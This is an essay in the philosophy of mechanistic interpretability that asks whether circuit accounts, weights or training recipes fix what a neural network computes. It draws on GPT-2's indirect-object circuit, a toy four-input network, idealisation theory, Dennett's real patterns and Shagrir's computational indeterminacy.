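One description of how a network detects curves also held for a second set of weights. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe how Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier. Its circuit for detecting curves has about 50,000 weights in five layers. The researchers concluded that the circuit detects edges, combines them into lines and early curves, and combines those into full curves. One of them then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow this description, and the new network responded to the same images in much the same way as the original. Because the new network copied the original's structure, the experiment doesn't show that the description would hold in a different architecture.

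The finding about S-inhibition heads describes both an algorithm and its implementation. These heads mark the repeated name mainly by its position ("the fourth word") rather than by the name itself ("John"). Wang and colleagues compare this to a pointer, which an ordinary program with no attention heads could also use. But the claim that the heads write this information into other heads' queries describes the implementation, since it can be true only of networks that have queries. Findings about directions also combine the two. Rotating the running sum's coordinates changes the direction that encodes number, but the model still represents number and uses it as before.

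A vague statement can be true of a network without describing its algorithm. For example, "The model outputs the indirect object" is true of every network that identifies indirect objects correctly, but it doesn't include any of the steps. A statement of an algorithm should therefore be false of some network that gets the same answers another way.

The three-step procedure of finding the names, removing repeated ones and outputting the one that remains meets this condition. Wang and colleagues also mention a second method, choosing the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. Both give "Mary" for the original sentence, but only the second still works when an extra sentence repeats "Mary". GPT-2 makes more mistakes on such passages, which suggests that it relies on repetition. But it still gets most of them right, and the three steps don't explain how.

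A more basic limitation is that we must already know that two real networks carry out the same procedure before we can use the test on them. Moschovakis raised a similar objection to defining mergesort as whatever all mergesort programs have in common. We can use the test to identify what kind of claim a statement makes, but not to determine whether the claim is true.

### How much of the field describes algorithms?

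Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, say that a great many studies treat finding a component that affects behaviour as a full explanation, without explaining what the component does. They cite research on factual recall in which knowing which layers carry a fact did not guarantee that researchers could edit it there.

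They propose four levels of explanation and illustrate them with the completion of "The capital of France is". The computational level defines the task, which is to supply the missing part of a fact. At the algorithmic level, the model might raise the scores of words associated with France and of words associated with capitals, combine the scores and choose the word with the highest total. The third level contains the basic operations, such as retrieving stored information from a memory when a pattern is detected. The implementation level specifies which layers provide that memory.

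Vilas and colleagues want findings at each level to constrain the others. If a transformer can't perform an operation, researchers can reject any algorithm that needs it. Once they propose a step in an algorithm, they also know what to look for in a component. Neuroscientists had long known which parts of the brain process speech, but they understood what each part does much better after proposing the steps of the process.

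Vilas and colleagues count the indirect-object study as describing both an algorithm and its implementation, which fits the table above. They also observe that researchers often don't say which models a mechanism should apply to. This makes it hard to know whether a different result in GPT-2 medium counts against the original claim.

Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) are more critical of the field as a whole in *We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*. They regard the indirect-object circuit as a useful combination of basic operations, but say such findings are still fragmented and there are few studies of which algorithms language models use. He, Achterberg and colleagues also say much of the research has focused on implementation.

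Eberle and colleagues' own case study shows how hard it is to do better. They described a small set of connected rooms to Llama 3.1 and asked whether a given path led to the goal. Breadth-first search checks every room one step away before going further, while depth-first search follows one route to its end before trying another. For each layer, they took the two rooms with the most similar activations as the model's current step. On average, the resulting sequence matched only 18% of the steps of breadth-first search and 24% of those of depth-first search. A model ten times larger gave similar results.

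This is evidence against a search that visits one pair of rooms per layer. It is weaker evidence against search in general, because a model could consider several rooms in one layer, or consider rooms without making their activations similar. The activations changed smoothly from layer to layer, with no obvious boundaries between steps. The attention patterns suggested that the model gradually concentrates on the path to the goal, but Eberle and colleagues don't claim to have found the algorithm.

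Davies and Khakzar are more optimistic. They compare the field to psychology in the 1960s, when researchers who had studied only behaviour began to study mental representations and processes. They divide research on models' internals into semantic interpretation (what a model represents) and algorithmic interpretation (what it does with those representations). They classify circuit research as algorithmic, although many circuit studies mainly report locations in the network.

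They also say that, as far as they knew in 2024, researchers had needed a full description of an algorithm before they could find its circuit in a real language model. If so, the match between circuits and familiar procedures is less surprising, because researchers find only what they thought to look for. This criticism applies only partly to the indirect-object study. Wang and colleagues chose the task because it has a simple solution, but their three steps don't include a position signal, which they discovered by tracing effects back from the output. Researchers have since made attribution graphs, which don't require an algorithm in advance.

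Researchers may find the correct algorithm for one task and still know little about the rest of the model. Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires an account of how the whole system is organised. They say researchers should build one as biologists do, by dividing the system into working parts, locating each function and putting the parts back together. In one of their examples, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, misclassified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a "phone" label on it. Researchers could explain the error after they found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. But Kästner and Crook's main example of success, the work on InceptionV1, covers only the network's first five layers.

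Williams and colleagues question whether a system has one correct division into parts. Biologists can treat a neuron's firing as a single event or explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell. Both accounts describe mechanisms, and neither is more real than the other. Similarly, "copies the name" could be one step in an account of GPT-2 or something to explain by matrix multiplication. On this view, researchers should choose a division that helps them understand, predict or control the model for a particular purpose. Some divisions are still better than others for a given purpose, and an experiment such as rebuilding the curve detector can show that an account is wrong.

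### Measuring whether two models share an interpretation

In March 2026, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva proposed a way to tell whether two models work alike without first finding out how either one works. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, they call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those models, so they generate examples by altering components of a model that don't affect its behaviour on the task. Each altered model should have the same interpretation as the original.

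Their measure, called congruity, compares a model with its own variant and with the other model. It treats two models as close if a linear function can accurately predict each one's activations from the other's. If models A and B share an interpretation, B should be closer to A than A's own variant is about half the time. If they don't, the variant should nearly always be closer. The researchers make this comparison from A's side and from B's side, and repeat the pair of comparisons n times. If the variant is at least as close in s of the comparisons, then

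congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

With n = 10, there are 20 comparisons. Congruity is 0 if the variant wins all 20, 0.7 if it wins 13, and 1 if it wins 10.

They first tested the measure on networks whose procedures they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six procedures begin by sorting the list, and one of these four then checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. One of these two replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, so 3, 1, 2 becomes 2, 0, 1. The list 1, 2, 2 becomes 0, 1, 1, and the repeated 1 shows that there is a duplicate.

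Sun and Toneva made 100 networks for each procedure, with different weights and two to six layers. Congruity was high between networks that used the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting procedures and 0.01 between that group and the other two. The measure can therefore detect a shared procedure despite differences in weights and architecture. The test was favourable, though, because Sun and Toneva had trained all the networks for a procedure to match the same compiled program. Networks that learn a procedure independently might resemble one another less.

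They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the small and medium versions of GPT-2 and a different one in Pythia models of several sizes. Congruity scores fit this finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and the researchers aren't sure why.

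These results suggest that some findings about a small model may apply to a larger one in the same family. But models in a family share a design and much of their training data, which could make their activations similar whatever procedure they use. Pythia may still follow the three steps despite the low score between families, because the measure can separate models that fit the same rough description. In the first experiment, procedures that all began by sorting still had fairly low scores.

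Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. GPT-2's activations when it predicted ordinary text had a congruity of 0.48 with its activations when it named parts of speech. Sun and Toneva expected a higher score for predicting closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend heavily on grammar, and they found one. But a score of 0.48 doesn't mean that the two tasks share about half of an algorithm.

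We also can't tell from a high score what the shared interpretation is. The level of detail at which it holds depends on which alterations the researchers use to make the variants. Sun and Toneva prove that researchers must make some such choice. If we can describe each model at any level we like, any two models that give the same outputs share an interpretation, because we can describe both as a single step from input to output. To say that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium run the same algorithm, we therefore have to say which intermediate results the algorithm includes.

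## Is an approximate circuit an idealisation, a real pattern or an error?

Even after researchers have chosen which intermediate results to include, their account rarely matches the model exactly. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. On the input (1, 0, 0.004, 0), the three questions about pairs give the answer "same", while the four-input network outputs "different". Such an account might be an error, an idealisation (a knowingly false simplification made to aid explanation), or a description of a real pattern that has exceptions.

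How often the small network departs from the three questions depends on which inputs are allowed. It does so only when both pairs are unequal and one gap is more than 199 times the other. If the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1 with at most two decimal places, this never happens, because the largest gap is 1 and the smallest nonzero gap is 0.01. With three decimal places, there are about a trillion possible inputs, and the three questions give the wrong answer on 4.8 billion of them, or 0.48%. They are therefore right about 99.5% of the time, which is only slightly more often than always guessing "same". That guess would be right 99.3% of the time, because the network answers "different" on only 0.68% of these inputs.

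### Explanations that must be wrong

Rudin (2018) takes the strictest view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that explanations of a complicated model "must be wrong", because if one matched the model perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the model. She was writing about simple models that researchers build to imitate a complicated one. If the imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are incorrect, and users may not know which.

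An imitation can also match a model's outputs while using different information. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of its predictions that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race could imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. She would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

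Circuit researchers can answer the COMPAS objection because they intervene on the model's own parts as well as comparing outputs. The rest of Rudin's argument is harder to answer. The formula |a − b| − 0.99(a + b) fits the four-input network perfectly and, as she would predict, anyone who has it can discard the network. Nobody has such a formula for a language model. The tensor description fits much better than any circuit, but Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, say that a complete mathematical description would be useless on its own for explaining what a model does in a specific context. If every mismatch is an error, anyone who wants to understand a language model has to accept some errors.

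They can still prefer errors whose location they know. We know exactly where the three questions fail. Researchers have found individual sentences on which the indirect-object circuit differs greatly from GPT-2, but not a rule that identifies such sentences.

### Leaving out and distorting

Scientists often use descriptions they know to be false. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines idealisation as the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories. Leaving something out isn't necessarily a distortion. *SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024) gives the example of the London Underground map, which leaves out detail but also distorts the route by drawing winding tunnels as neat lines.

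Accounts of circuits usually both leave things out and assume things that are false. A diagram of the indirect-object circuit leaves out GPT-2's feed-forward layers, and the standard test of the circuit treats every attention head outside it as if that head always produced its average output, which is false. An omission can also make an account false. The three questions leave out the sizes of the gaps, which is harmless when the gaps are 1 and 0.5 but makes the account false when they are 1 and 0.004.

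Weisberg distinguishes three kinds of idealisation. Galilean idealisation introduces distortions to make a problem easier to handle, and scientists expect to remove them as their methods improve. The frozen attention patterns in attribution graphs could be an example. Minimalist idealisation keeps only the factors that make a difference to the result. Multiple-models idealisation uses several incompatible models of one thing for different purposes, as when researchers find one circuit by replacing values with zero and another by replacing them with values from other inputs.

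The philosopher Michael Strevens gives a strict account of minimalist idealisation, in which a model may distort only what makes no difference. The standard example, the ideal gas law, relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature by treating its molecules as if they never interacted. Their interactions have only a tiny effect at low pressure and high temperature. Sullivan notes that physicists can check this by adding terms for the interactions, whose contributions become vanishingly small under these conditions. At high pressure the law fails, and physicists use others, such as the van der Waals equation.

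On this account, the three questions are a legitimate idealisation for inputs with two decimal places, because the size of an unequal gap makes no difference to the verdict until the ratio passes 199. Above that, we need the exact formula, just as physicists need the van der Waals equation at high pressure. Anyone who applies the three questions at 0.004 is using them outside their range.

The indirect-object circuit fits less well, because GPT-2 can't do the task without the feed-forward layers that the circuit omits. Adding detail doesn't steadily improve the match either. A simpler circuit came closer to GPT-2's score gap, presumably because some of its errors cancelled out.

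Philosophers disagree about whether scientists must be able to undo an idealisation to justify it. In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, Luo and Chua (2026) argue that the standard account of how to undo one is itself too idealised, and they use examples from physics to defend looser accounts. Circuit researchers have an unusual advantage because they can restore the omitted parts one at a time until they recover the original model.

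### Focusing on one cause

Angela Potochnik, another philosopher of science, permits much larger distortions. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) describes her example of vampire bats. The bats have to feed every night, and they share blood with bats that failed to find any. Biologists explain the sharing with a model in which two bats meet repeatedly and each does better in the long run by returning favours. The model assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction. Population size and sexual reproduction affect how bats evolve, but ignoring them makes it easier to see one causal pattern, the long-term benefit of returning favours.

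By this standard, the behaviour of GPT-2 that the three-step procedure misses can have real causes of its own. We can test the account by changing the cause it names and checking for the predicted effect. GPT-2 makes more errors when an added sentence repeats "Mary", which supports the claim that it relies on repetition. But it still gets most of these passages right, so other causes must also matter.

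Fleisher uses the work of Strevens, Potochnik and others to defend tools such as LIME. LIME explains a single decision by making small changes to the input and fitting a simple linear equation to the results. For a rejected loan application, the equation might show that the applicant's debt mattered most. Critics call this a rationalisation, because the equation works differently from the network and sometimes gives a different result. Fleisher replies that the ideal gas law also misdescribes how gases work and is sometimes inaccurate, yet it helps people understand them.

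He suggests that a false assumption is more likely to be a useful idealisation if it makes the model simpler, indicates which factors make no difference, and directs attention to a causal pattern of interest. He admits that a bad model can also be simple, and that different tools often identify different features as important to the same decision.

Circuits are weakest as idealisations because they don't show which omissions are deliberate simplifications. A physicist knows that molecules interact, and so recognises an equation that sets their interaction to zero as a simplification, but a reader of a circuit diagram can't tell whether a missing attention head is unimportant or the researchers failed to find it.

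### Telling idealisation from deception

Sullivan thinks we need to test whether an explanation succeeds as an idealisation, not only whether it has the right aims. In 2021, a Dutch health institute built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the institute assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This assumption overstated farms' share of the pollution and was later dropped. Under Sullivan's framework, we check whether a distortion suits the explanation's purpose, whether the method behind it is justified, whether the explanation passes a suitable test, and whether its users understand its limits.

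She considers three rules that could serve as the test:

- Map: the explanation gives the same output as the model on every input.
- Elimination: removing any selection of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the model's output unchanged.
- Probability: a rule such as one of these holds with a probability above some threshold.

Sullivan's elimination rule resembles the usual test of a circuit but is stricter. Researchers usually remove everything outside the circuit at once, while the rule covers every possible selection of those parts. The six-part account of "The princess lost her crown" failed when an adversary put back some of the removed parts, so it breaks the rule and is not a successful idealisation of the model.

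For the four-input network, the result depends on what the network is used for. If the network compares shapes coded as zeros and ones, the three questions satisfy the map rule, and the size of an unequal gap is irrelevant. If it compares lengths to the nearest thousandth, shrinking one gap from 0.5 to 0.004 while the other stays at 1 changes the verdict, so the map and elimination rules both fail. The three questions would still pass the probability version of the map rule with a threshold of 99%, but so would always guessing "same". A high threshold means little unless the explanation also does much better than a trivial guess.

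### Dennett's noisy bar code

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks when an imperfect pattern is really there. His main concern was beliefs, which help us predict what people will do even if they don't correspond to separate structures in the brain. He begins with a simpler case, six small pictures. Each began as ten rows of 90 dots, alternating ten black and ten white to make five black bars. A program then added between 1% and 50% random noise to each picture.

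Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. For the picture with 1% noise, it is shorter to describe the bar code and list the nine wrong dots. Ten bits are enough to identify any of the 900 positions, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the list takes about 90 bits. Even with some extra bits for the bar code, the total is far below 900. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone can come up with it.

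With 10% noise, a list of the 90 wrong dots takes 900 bits and saves nothing. But more efficient codes exist. The last column of this table gives the shortest average length that information theory allows for random errors, again without the bar code itself:

| Noise | Wrong dots | Simple list | Best possible code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 bits | 73 bits |
| 10% | 90 | 900 bits | 422 bits |
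| 25% | 225 | 2,250 bits | 730 bits |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 bits | 900 bits |

The bar code is therefore still a real pattern at 25% noise, but at 50% there is nothing left to save.

We can do the same count for the four-input network's answers on inputs with three decimal places. A full table needs one bit for each of the trillion inputs, and identifying an exception takes 40 bits:

| Description | Exceptions | Bits to list them |
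|---|---|---|
| Always "same" | 6.8 billion | 274 billion |
| The three questions | 4.8 billion | 193 billion |
| The three questions, but "different" if both pairs are unequal and one gap is over 199 times the other | 0 | 0 |

By Dennett's standard, the three questions describe a real pattern, but so does the rule "always 'same'". Dennett accepts this kind of result, writing that any description that improves on the full version "is the description of a real pattern in the data". So the fact that several algorithms can match one network doesn't show that any of them is unreal. But calling a circuit a real pattern is weak praise until someone compares the circuit with its rivals.

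Dennett adds that for some purposes we can just say "bar code with 25% noise" without listing the exceptions. That would be a mistake here, because the exceptions to the three questions aren't random, and one extra clause covers them all. Similarly, if a short rule predicts where a circuit fails, a better description exists.

Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar choice between a simple algorithm that fits a network almost perfectly and a more complicated one that fits it exactly. By their definition, the network strictly implements only the exact one. They suggest that the simple one might still explain more, partly because simple algorithms may be better guides to new cases. In this example, the exact one is the better guide, because someone who had seen only inputs with two decimal places would naturally settle on the three questions and then make wrong predictions about inputs with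 three decimal places.

The bit count must also include the translation between the network and the account. Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, points out that a row of zeros could be said to contain every prime number if the reader has instructions for which positions to pick. The information is in the instructions, and an alignment map that works as a lookup table has the same fault. Its length would cancel any saving. But counting bits wouldn't exclude parasite features, because they need only a small map.

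Some philosophers doubt that a successful simplification reveals a pattern in the system itself. Mazviita Chirimuuta argues this about the brain in a book reviewed by Burnston (2024) in *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*. One of her reasons is that nobody can look at the brain without relying on some model of it. This reason is weaker for neural networks, because researchers have all the weights and can compare any simplified account with them.

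### Levels that predict their own future

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Bernhard Geiger and colleagues (2024) offer a stricter standard for a genuine level of description. They compare such a level to software. When a computer runs c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on the details of individual electrons.

In general, let X be a detailed description of a system and Z a summary of it. The summary is informationally closed if

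I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

where I measures, in bits, how much one thing tells us about another. In other words, knowing the details doesn't help anyone predict the summary's future. Rosas and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to causal closure, which holds when every past difference that matters to the summary's future is visible in the summary itself.

Their theory covers processes that unfold in time, but we can apply it to a forward pass by treating the layers as successive moments. If the summary after the first layer of the four-input network records only whether each pair is equal, it determines the verdict for inputs with up to two decimal places, so the level is closed. With three decimal places the level isn't closed, because when both pairs are unequal, the verdict also depends on the sizes of the gaps.

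We can measure how far the level is from being closed. For randomly chosen inputs with three decimal places, the sizes of the gaps provide an average of 0.059 bits of information about the verdict, while the two yes-or-no answers provide only 0.015 bits, about a quarter as much. Both figures are small because nearly all the verdicts are "same". An account that gets 99.5% of the answers right can therefore miss three-quarters of the information that determines them. A graded measure is useful here because, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out, exact causal abstraction either holds or doesn't, which makes partial explanations hard to assess.

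Closure doesn't pick out a single level. The full set of activations is closed, and so are the sizes of the two gaps, although these don't show which number in each pair is larger. Rosas and colleagues note that a summary that always equals 1 is also closed, as is one that tracks only random noise. They set both summaries aside because no computation takes place in them.

The equivalent test for a circuit is whether activations outside it help to predict what its parts will do next. An account of the indirect-object circuit that left out the backup heads would wrongly predict a large fall in the score gap when researchers ablate the name movers, even if it worked well for ordinary runs. The full circuit includes the main backups, but it relies on feed-forward layers that it doesn't describe. It is closed only if its heads determine everything relevant that those layers contribute. The faithfulness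 test doesn't check this because it leaves the layers in place.

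## Which description fixes what the model computes?

A description might fix what a network computes by determining every output, by specifying which function the network computes and what its inputs and outputs represent, or by explaining why the network gives the answers it does.

The weights and tensor operations determine every output, apart from rounding, and a typical circuit doesn't. But the formula |a − b| − 0.99(a + b) also gives every output of the four-input network. A complete record of a network's training determines its outputs too, since anyone with the code, the data and the random starting numbers could train the same network again, apart from rounding. If determining the outputs were enough to make a description the algorithm, the formula and the training record would qualify as well as the weights.

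### One device, two functions

In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) argues that we can know everything a system does and still not know which function it computes. His example is an electronic device with two inputs and one output, each of which can carry a low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6) or high (7–10) voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

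To use the device for logic, we have to sort the three voltages into 0s and 1s, and there are two natural ways to do it:

| Inputs (in either order) | Output | Only high counts as 1 | Medium and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, medium | Medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, low | Medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Medium, medium | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
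| Medium, low | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If only high counts as 1, the device follows the truth table for AND, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If medium also counts as 1, it follows the truth table for OR, whose output is 1 when at least one input is 1.

Each grouping joins neighbouring voltages and works for any inputs the device might receive, unlike the mapping for Putnam's rock, so Chalmers's requirements allow both.

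Larger circuits can be ambiguous in the same way. Shagrir describes a second device whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If both devices receive the same two inputs and only high counts as 1, together they add two binary digits, with the original device supplying the carry. If medium also counts as 1, both devices are OR gates.

In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) call computation indeterminate when a system could be computing any of several functions and "there is no fact of the matter" which one it is. *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* (Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir) points out that the ambiguity can also arise after we have grouped the voltages. If we read 1 as "false" and 0 as "true", an AND gate becomes an OR gate. Similarly, a slide rule adds two lengths, but the user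 reads off a product because its scale is logarithmic.

### Reading a network's output

The four-input network has three possible outputs when its inputs are zeros and ones, so we can read it in several ways too:

| Pairs that match | Output | Is it above zero? | Is it zero? | Is it below −1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | No | Yes | No |
| One | 0.01 | Yes | No | No |
| Neither | −1.98 | No | No | Yes |

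Someone who checks whether the output is above zero learns whether the two comparisons disagree. Someone who checks whether it is zero learns whether both pairs match, and someone who checks whether it is below −1 learns whether neither does. All 36 weights are the same in each case. The rule for reading the output isn't one of them, and neither is the fact that the inputs stand for shapes. (The published network's final ReLU turns −1.98 into 0, which leaves only the comparison of the two pairs.)

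A language model's output is less open to interpretation. Each score has an index, and a separate vocabulary list gives the token for each index. The weights and this list together determine which text the model is likely to write, but no similar list gives the meanings of the model's internal activations.

### What settles the function?

Shagrir holds that a system's content, meaning what its states represent, determines what it computes. Suppose the three-voltage device is part of a sensor in which low and medium voltages both indicate an apple and a high voltage indicates an orange. Then it computes AND. If we move it to a place where medium voltages also indicate oranges, it computes OR. Replacing apples and oranges with red and green would not change which function it computes, because only the grouping of voltages matters. Shagrir accepts that the device implements both functions in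 both places, but says that it computes only the one that fits its content.

Other philosophers, including Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo, say the device's real computation is the more basic pattern with three kinds of state, and that AND and OR are uses people make of it. Someone who thinks only the weights fix a network's computation could argue the same way. Shagrir objects that an ordinary AND gate, which has only two kinds of state, could then never perform the same computation as the three-voltage device, even if both did the same job in identical sensors.

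Frances Egan agrees that facts outside a device can matter to what it computes, but denies that they have to be facts about content. Oron Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* describes a gate that controls an arm with two touch sensors. In one arrangement, touch produces high voltages and either sensor can move the arm, so we would explain the movement by saying the gate computes OR. In the other, touch produces low voltages and the arm moves only if both sensors are touched, so we would say the gate computes AND. Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the voltages and the gate's response to them already explain what the arm does. She calls talk of what the voltages represent a "gloss" on these causes.

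*The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) doesn't treat indeterminacy as a problem that needs a solution. Indeterminacy is also common, because swapping 0 and 1 throughout changes most logical functions. Some, such as NOT, stay the same, but only one in 65,536 functions of five inputs does. The paper concludes that a scientist who says that part of a brain computes one function rather than another must also examine what surrounds that part.

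Fresco and colleagues discuss a neuron that helps locusts escape from approaching objects by combining an object's apparent size with its speed. Neuroscientists found evidence that the neuron roughly takes the logarithms of these quantities, adds them, and then reverses the logarithm, which amounts to multiplying. Considered alone, the place where the signals meet could be adding or multiplying, but the steps before and after it single out multiplication. Fresco and colleagues add that the middle step remains indeterminate, because other parts of the locust's visual system might use the same sum differently.

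The networks in *The Discrete-Log Clock* are similar. They multiply by adding labels, so a researcher who studied only the middle of one might conclude that it adds. To find out what the addition is for, the researcher has to trace how the network encodes its inputs and decodes its results. Those connections are in the weights, which supports Egan's view that causes mostly determine what a system computes. But the researcher also has to know which number each input stands for.

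### Who decides that an answer is a mistake?

We often want to explain an answer because it is wrong, and Geiger and colleagues argue that a simple algorithm can be better for this purpose than an exact one. They imagine a network that follows the three questions about pairs almost perfectly. For one unequal pair, it enters the state it normally enters for equal pairs and gives the wrong verdict. The simple algorithm supports the natural explanation that the network mistook the pair for an equal one. Strictly, the network implements a messier algorithm, which tests whether the pair is equal or is this particular exception, and by that algorithm it made no mistake.

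On many philosophical accounts, a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. If we always choose the algorithm that fits the network best, none of the network's states can count as misrepresenting anything, so on these accounts we have no reason to say that they represent anything.

The argument works only if some standard makes the exception a mistake. Geiger and colleagues mention that a larger system might treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it. Training is an obvious source of correction, since it adjusts the weights whenever the output differs from an example. But the adjustments stop when training does, and the examples may be wrong. For instance, training rewards a text-predicting model for reproducing a common misspelling wherever people would have made it, which someone using the model to proofread would call an error.

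Simplicity, the other standard they suggest, gives strange results for the sparse model that averages its open brackets. When the model closes a long nested list with only one bracket, it is following its short algorithm faithfully, so by this standard it has made no mistake, even though the Python code won't run.

Judging the network by what its users want gives a more sensible verdict in both cases, but users can want different things. On the input (1, 0, 0.004, 0), the four-input network outputs "different", which is a mistake if the user wants it to compare the two relations. But the network also detects perfectly whether one gap is more than 199 times the other, so the same output is correct for a user who wants to know that.

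*Miscomputing Individualistically*, a philosophical post about computing errors, argues that errors are easier to explain if a system's physical structure alone determines what it computes. In the four-input network, errors seem harder to explain on that view, because nothing in the weights makes "different" the wrong answer at 0.004.

The argument from error also has a gap, because a mistake is not evidence that the network follows the three questions. We can recognize a mistake by knowing only the right answer, which is the same for every correct procedure for the task. The three questions help us locate the mistake. At 0.004, the first hidden layer correctly records that both pairs are unequal, so the network hasn't mistaken an unequal pair for an equal one, which is the error in Geiger and colleagues' example. It fails when it compares the two results.

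### Is the training recipe the only short description?

The argument from error also assumes that the network nearly follows a simple algorithm. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that a network trained on a complicated task may not follow one. A programmer can define an image-recognition network in fewer than 100 lines of code, but training sets the values of millions of weights. They think people understand such a network's architecture, training objective and learning rule, and that there may be no compact account of the rest.

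Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows just three rules is unbeatable. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go as well as the best programs. However many rules a Go manual contains, it still leaves out others that matter a great deal.

Lillicrap and Kording expect the same of any system that knows a lot about the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. No principle generates these facts, so a network has to store them. A physicist can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because the atoms are interchangeable, but a brain's cells may all be different.

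They accept that someone may still find a compact language for describing trained networks, and they propose a good test for it. People should be able to use the language to write a powerful network without training it. Researchers have passed a small version of this test by setting the weights of a curve detector by hand. Nobody has written a competitive language model this way, and even Bushnaq and colleagues' shorter description of a small language model was only a rough approximation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability research, also concludes that current approaches do not provide a holistic understanding.

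So the later findings count against Lillicrap and Kording's pessimism about particular tasks, but not yet about whole models. Their argument also applies better to facts than to procedures. A model may have to store each fact about balloons separately, but GPT-2 can use the same attention heads to copy "Mary" or any other name.

As a description, the training recipe doesn't distinguish Nanda and colleagues' network when it had only memorised its examples from the same network after it had learned to add angles. It also isn't short once we include the data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether a description of how vision works must include all of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures. It suggests that a shorter description may exist, since only certain sets of weights do the task well and these may share essential properties.

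The training recipe is more useful to someone who wants to change a network. Lillicrap and Kording point out that a person who had the trained weights but didn't know how training worked could do little with them beyond the original task. Geiger and colleagues agree that predicting what a system will learn next requires some knowledge of how it learns.

### Does the answer depend on the question?

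If the weights alone fix the computation, we can say exactly what every network computes, including those for which nobody has found an algorithm. But we can't learn from the weights how to read the output or what counts as a mistake.

If the higher-level algorithm fixes the computation, we can describe what the network is doing in terms of its task, and sometimes predict how it will handle new versions of that task. Geiger and colleagues cite research in which locating a model's internal variables helped predict its answers when the wording changed, such as when a price was given in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. But several algorithms may fit a network equally well, or none may fit closely, and even one that fits well doesn't determine the outputs it predicts incorrectly.

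The better conclusion is that which description fixes what the model computes depends on what we are asking. Choosing the question doesn't let us choose the answer, so this view differs from Searle's claim that observers assign computations to objects. Once we say that outputs above zero mean "different" and that the task is to compare two relations, it is true that the network is wrong at 0.004 and that the error arises in the last comparison.

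To repair the network, we would need both descriptions. We could use the three questions to find the step that fails, and the weights to see how far we can correct it. Changing both copies of −0.99 to −0.999 gives the right answer at 0.004, because one unequal gap must now be more than 1,999 times the other for the network to answer wrongly. Changing them to −1 would make the network answer "same" to every input.
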